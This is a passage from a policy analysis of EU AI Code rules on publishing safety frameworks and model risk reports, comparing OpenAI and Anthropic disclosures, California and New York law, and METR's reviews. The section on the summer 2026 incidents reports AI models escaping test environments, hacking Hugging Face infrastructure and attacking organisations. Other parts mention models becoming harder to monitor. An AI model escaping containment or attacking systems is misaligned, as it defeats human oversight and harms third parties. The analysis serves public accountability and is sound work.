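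The security objection is strong for some passages. A list of the defences around a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would help someone steal the weights. Detailed test results can also be dangerous. If a report showed that a model gives good advice on every step of making a weapon except one, a malicious reader would know which step to get human help with.

These reasons justify removing the passages concerned, but not withholding the company's thresholds, its rules on who can approve a release, or the general result of a test. The second draft already allowed redactions on safety grounds, so Google's claim that the public transparency requirements created security risks would have been more convincing if Google had explained which information would still be dangerous after redaction.

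### The work of preparing a public version

Google also complained that drafting and releasing reports every six months would keep essential staff away from its core business. Most of that work comes from reporting to the AI Office, which Google would have to do even if it published nothing.

But the groups were too quick to call the extra burden minor. Someone who understands the tests has to decide which results are dangerous to publish, lawyers have to look for commercial information, and outside evaluators may have a say in whether their findings are published. A Framework would not need this review often because it changes fairly rarely, but Model Reports need updating much more frequently, and each update would need another review. Neither Google nor the groups estimated the hours or money involved.

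Requiring publication would burden few companies if the drafters' estimate is right. According to Hugging Face, they expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted the estimate because smaller teams were increasingly building highly capable models.

The final text may not have reduced the work much, because a company has to write a summary and check it against the original, whereas it can make a redacted copy just by deleting passages.

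### Would public reports be less honest?

People may write less frankly for the public than for a regulator. Suppose a company skipped a planned test to meet a release date. Its staff might admit this in a confidential report, but if they expected journalists and opposing lawyers to read it, they might call it a change to the testing schedule. The AI Office would then get a less candid report too.

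Google and Microsoft did not raise this problem in the papers they filed. The joint paper came closest, arguing that outside assessors should not be able to publish their results because this "could disincentivize necessary cooperation". That argument was about assessors, but the same incentive could affect a company's own staff.

The usual reply is that companies can produce both a full version and a public version. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms may already remove confidential or security-sensitive material from their public risk reports, but they must send regulators the complete reports and explain why they removed it. The Code works the same way, except that companies do not have to explain what they left out of the public version.

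Having two versions solves the problem only if the people writing the full report know that the public will not see their exact words. A summary is better for this than a redacted copy, in which every remaining sentence comes straight from the original, so the final text improves on the first draft in this respect. However, a company can make the summary more reassuring than the report. The AI Office has both and could compare them, but the Code does not require it to.

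The worry that publication would make companies less honest applies mainly to Model Reports, in which they have to describe their own doubts and mistakes. A Framework consists mostly of rules, and a company that means to follow its rules has little reason to write them differently for the public. It could publish its Framework with a few redactions and publish only a summary of each Model Report.

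## What developers have published and what stays with the AI Office

Most leading AI developers publish some kind of safety framework, but the Code has had little influence on most of these documents. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish both a voluntary policy that dates from 2023 and a newer document for regulators. The table gives the Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta versions that were current in November 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared them with the measures in the Code.

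| Company | Document | Version or date | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | Voluntary policy, first published in 2023 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Summary of its Framework under the Code, and its framework under Californian law |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Updated February 2026 | Voluntary policy, first published in 2023 |
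| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Framework for Californian law and "other regulatory requirements" |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Voluntary policy, first published in 2024 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Voluntary policy, first published as a draft in February 2025 |
| Meta (not a signatory) | Frontier AI Framework | Version 1.1, July 2025 | Voluntary policy, first published in February 2025 |

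OpenAI's newer document is the only one that its developer presents as the summary the Code calls for, so it is the best evidence of what such a summary looks like in practice.

### OpenAI's summary

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* runs to about 20 pages and gives more information than it had to, since the Code sets no minimum content. OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. At the second tier for biological and chemical threats, a model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. At the third, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering process itself when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI also discloses that the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

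The public knows roughly what OpenAI would count as a more dangerous model, but some of the most useful parts of a Framework are missing. OpenAI gives no forecast of when its models will reach the next tier, although the Code requires one in the full document. It also does not say which safeguards it would add at each tier. It promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not release a model if the remaining risk is too high.

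OpenAI's summary gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The full Framework may contain tiers that the summary leaves out, but it seems more likely that it has none, because OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. Outsiders can see from the summary that OpenAI may have breached the Code, but only the AI Office can check whether it did.

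OpenAI published the document on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the duties for new models began and about two months before the Commission could enforce them. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so readers need both documents to understand that approach.

### Why companies would publish frameworks without the Code

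Many of these policies are older than the Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and several did so in early 2025, just before the next summit in Paris. At about that time, before anyone could sign the Code, Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found such passages from at least five companies. They did not judge whether the companies complied with the Code, and a relevant passage may fall well short of what a measure requires.

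The Future of Life Institute's comparison uses a similar method on the final text. It covers eight companies and lists published frameworks for five of them, with none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Meta is among the five although it refused to sign the Code, so a public framework is poor evidence that a company is following Measure 10.2. A companion table, the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), makes the same comparison for safeguards.

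Californian law also now requires publication. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of these risks and the role of any outside evaluators. Anthropic, which supported the law, wrote that it required companies to do what responsible ones already did, so that they could not quietly abandon their commitments later.

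SB 53 is stricter than Measure 10.2 in several ways. It requires companies to publish whether or not publication is "necessary". A company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are closer to the first draft of the Code than to the final one.

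The Californian rule also helps when a company loosens a threshold. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI makes the same commitment in its Frontier Governance Framework, so Europeans who read that document will learn why OpenAI changed a threshold, even if Measure 10.2 would have let the company withhold the reason.

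But SB 53 does not require a company to publish the Framework it wrote for the AI Office. OpenAI's published document serves as its complete framework under California law, but only as a summary of its Framework under the EU code. The document has no redactions for OpenAI to explain, and readers cannot tell what the longer European version contains.

New York's RAISE Act will add little. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought it close to the Californian law. Large developers will have to publish their frameworks, again with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot explain anything that companies have published so far.

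The Code may still have changed what companies write. When Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, also lists harmful manipulation. The Code covers that risk and SB 53 does not, so European rules are the most likely reason for the addition.

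### Reports on individual models

OpenAI says it records its assessment of each model in a Model Report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other documents at launch. In effect, it treats the system card as its summary of the Model Report, which Measure 10.2 arguably allows. But readers cannot tell how much of the confidential report the card reflects.

Anthropic publishes more. Besides system cards, it issues a risk report every three to six months under its own policy. Each report explains how Anthropic's models could cause catastrophic harm, what the company does to prevent this, and how large it thinks the remaining risk is. This is close to the "detailed argument" in a Model Report, which Measure 10.2 does not require anyone to publish.

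Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains details that a bare summary would probably have omitted. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) would cause a catastrophe from very low to low. It disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. It also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Under the Code, a model that never reaches the market may have no Model Report. The August report also describes changes to Anthropic's own policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

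At least one signatory has published a long, self-critical account of its risks. The published version of the August report has redactions, but some outsiders have read the redacted text.

### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports using material that is not public. For one of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

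Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could dispute Anthropic's reasoning but could not have known that the missing examples were worrying. The review was fairly brief, and Anthropic could veto it or redact any part. It made no redactions, so the public at least learned that the omissions mattered.

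A second case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than regulators and other companies expect. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

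The public statement was not false, but "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds well short of two, while the private figures put Anthropic very close to it. Any summary under Measure 10.2 could have the same problem, because the company chooses which sentence represents several pages of estimates and doubts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

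METR then wrote its own assessment of the speed-up, with extensive access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

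That reason is a serious one, because helping competitors build more powerful models faster could itself increase the risk. It also weakens the case for publishing with redactions. With research speed, unlike with risk thresholds, most of the evidence of risk may also be commercially sensitive, so a redacted Model Report might contain little that outsiders could check.

Redactions do not always do this much damage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it saw just five passages that the company had removed from the public version.

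METR's agreements with Anthropic for the two November publications allowed it to reveal whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Measure 10.2 has no equivalent to these arrangements.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and evaluators to publish much more of their underlying evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she reports that researchers at AI companies read one another's system cards and risk reports to learn how to handle practical problems such as monitoring, but that these documents rarely contain enough detail. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such information privately. If she is right, publishing only thin summaries leaves companies knowing less about safety, and the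 AI Office cannot easily fill the gap because it must protect each company's secrets from the others.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the incident both publicly and to the AI Office. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

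OpenAI's main statement on its European compliance that month, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026), describes the company's frameworks, system cards and work with outside testers, and has a section on cybersecurity, but does not mention the breach. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI applies its risk procedures to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get round human oversight. The public cannot tell from this whether the procedures covered the test that failed.

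*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by then. In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time and sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026).

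In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had judged the documents they voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Voluntary disclosure is therefore unlikely to be enough for outsiders, who cannot demand more information as the AI Office can.

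By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. An affected business or an outside researcher would want to know much the same things.

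Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research activities, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that escapes during a test. Herbosch considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. In that case, the AI Office might depend on voluntary disclosure too.

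Three of the organisations behind the July 2025 letter on publication (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) have since shifted some of their attention to enforcement. They wrote to EU leaders, pointing out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

### What the public still cannot read

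Measure 10.2 covers Frameworks and Model Reports, but not the Commission's questions, the companies' replies, or the serious incident reports that companies send to the AI Office. The public knows about the 2026 exchanges mainly from officials' remarks and journalists' sources, and about the incidents largely because the companies chose to disclose them.

None of the questions that officials or journalists have described is about publication, so they don't indicate how the AI Office interprets Measure 10.2. The sample Framework that METR (2025) drafted soon after the Code came out doesn't give companies a practical interpretation either. It includes a commitment to publish summaries "as necessary", which repeats the Measure's condition without explaining when it is met.

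It is unclear whether anyone has used the EU's 2001 law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, to ask the Commission for a Framework or a Model Report. The Commission would normally have to consult the company first. If only part of a document were confidential, it would have to release the rest. A request for a Framework would have a better chance than one for a Model Report, because companies already publish texts similar to Frameworks.

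The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic would be much harder to obtain, especially if the Commission opens formal investigations. In competition cases, EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that whole categories of documents are confidential, without examining each document. If the courts extended that presumption to the AI Act, the public could have the least access to a company's safety documents while the Commission was investigating that company.
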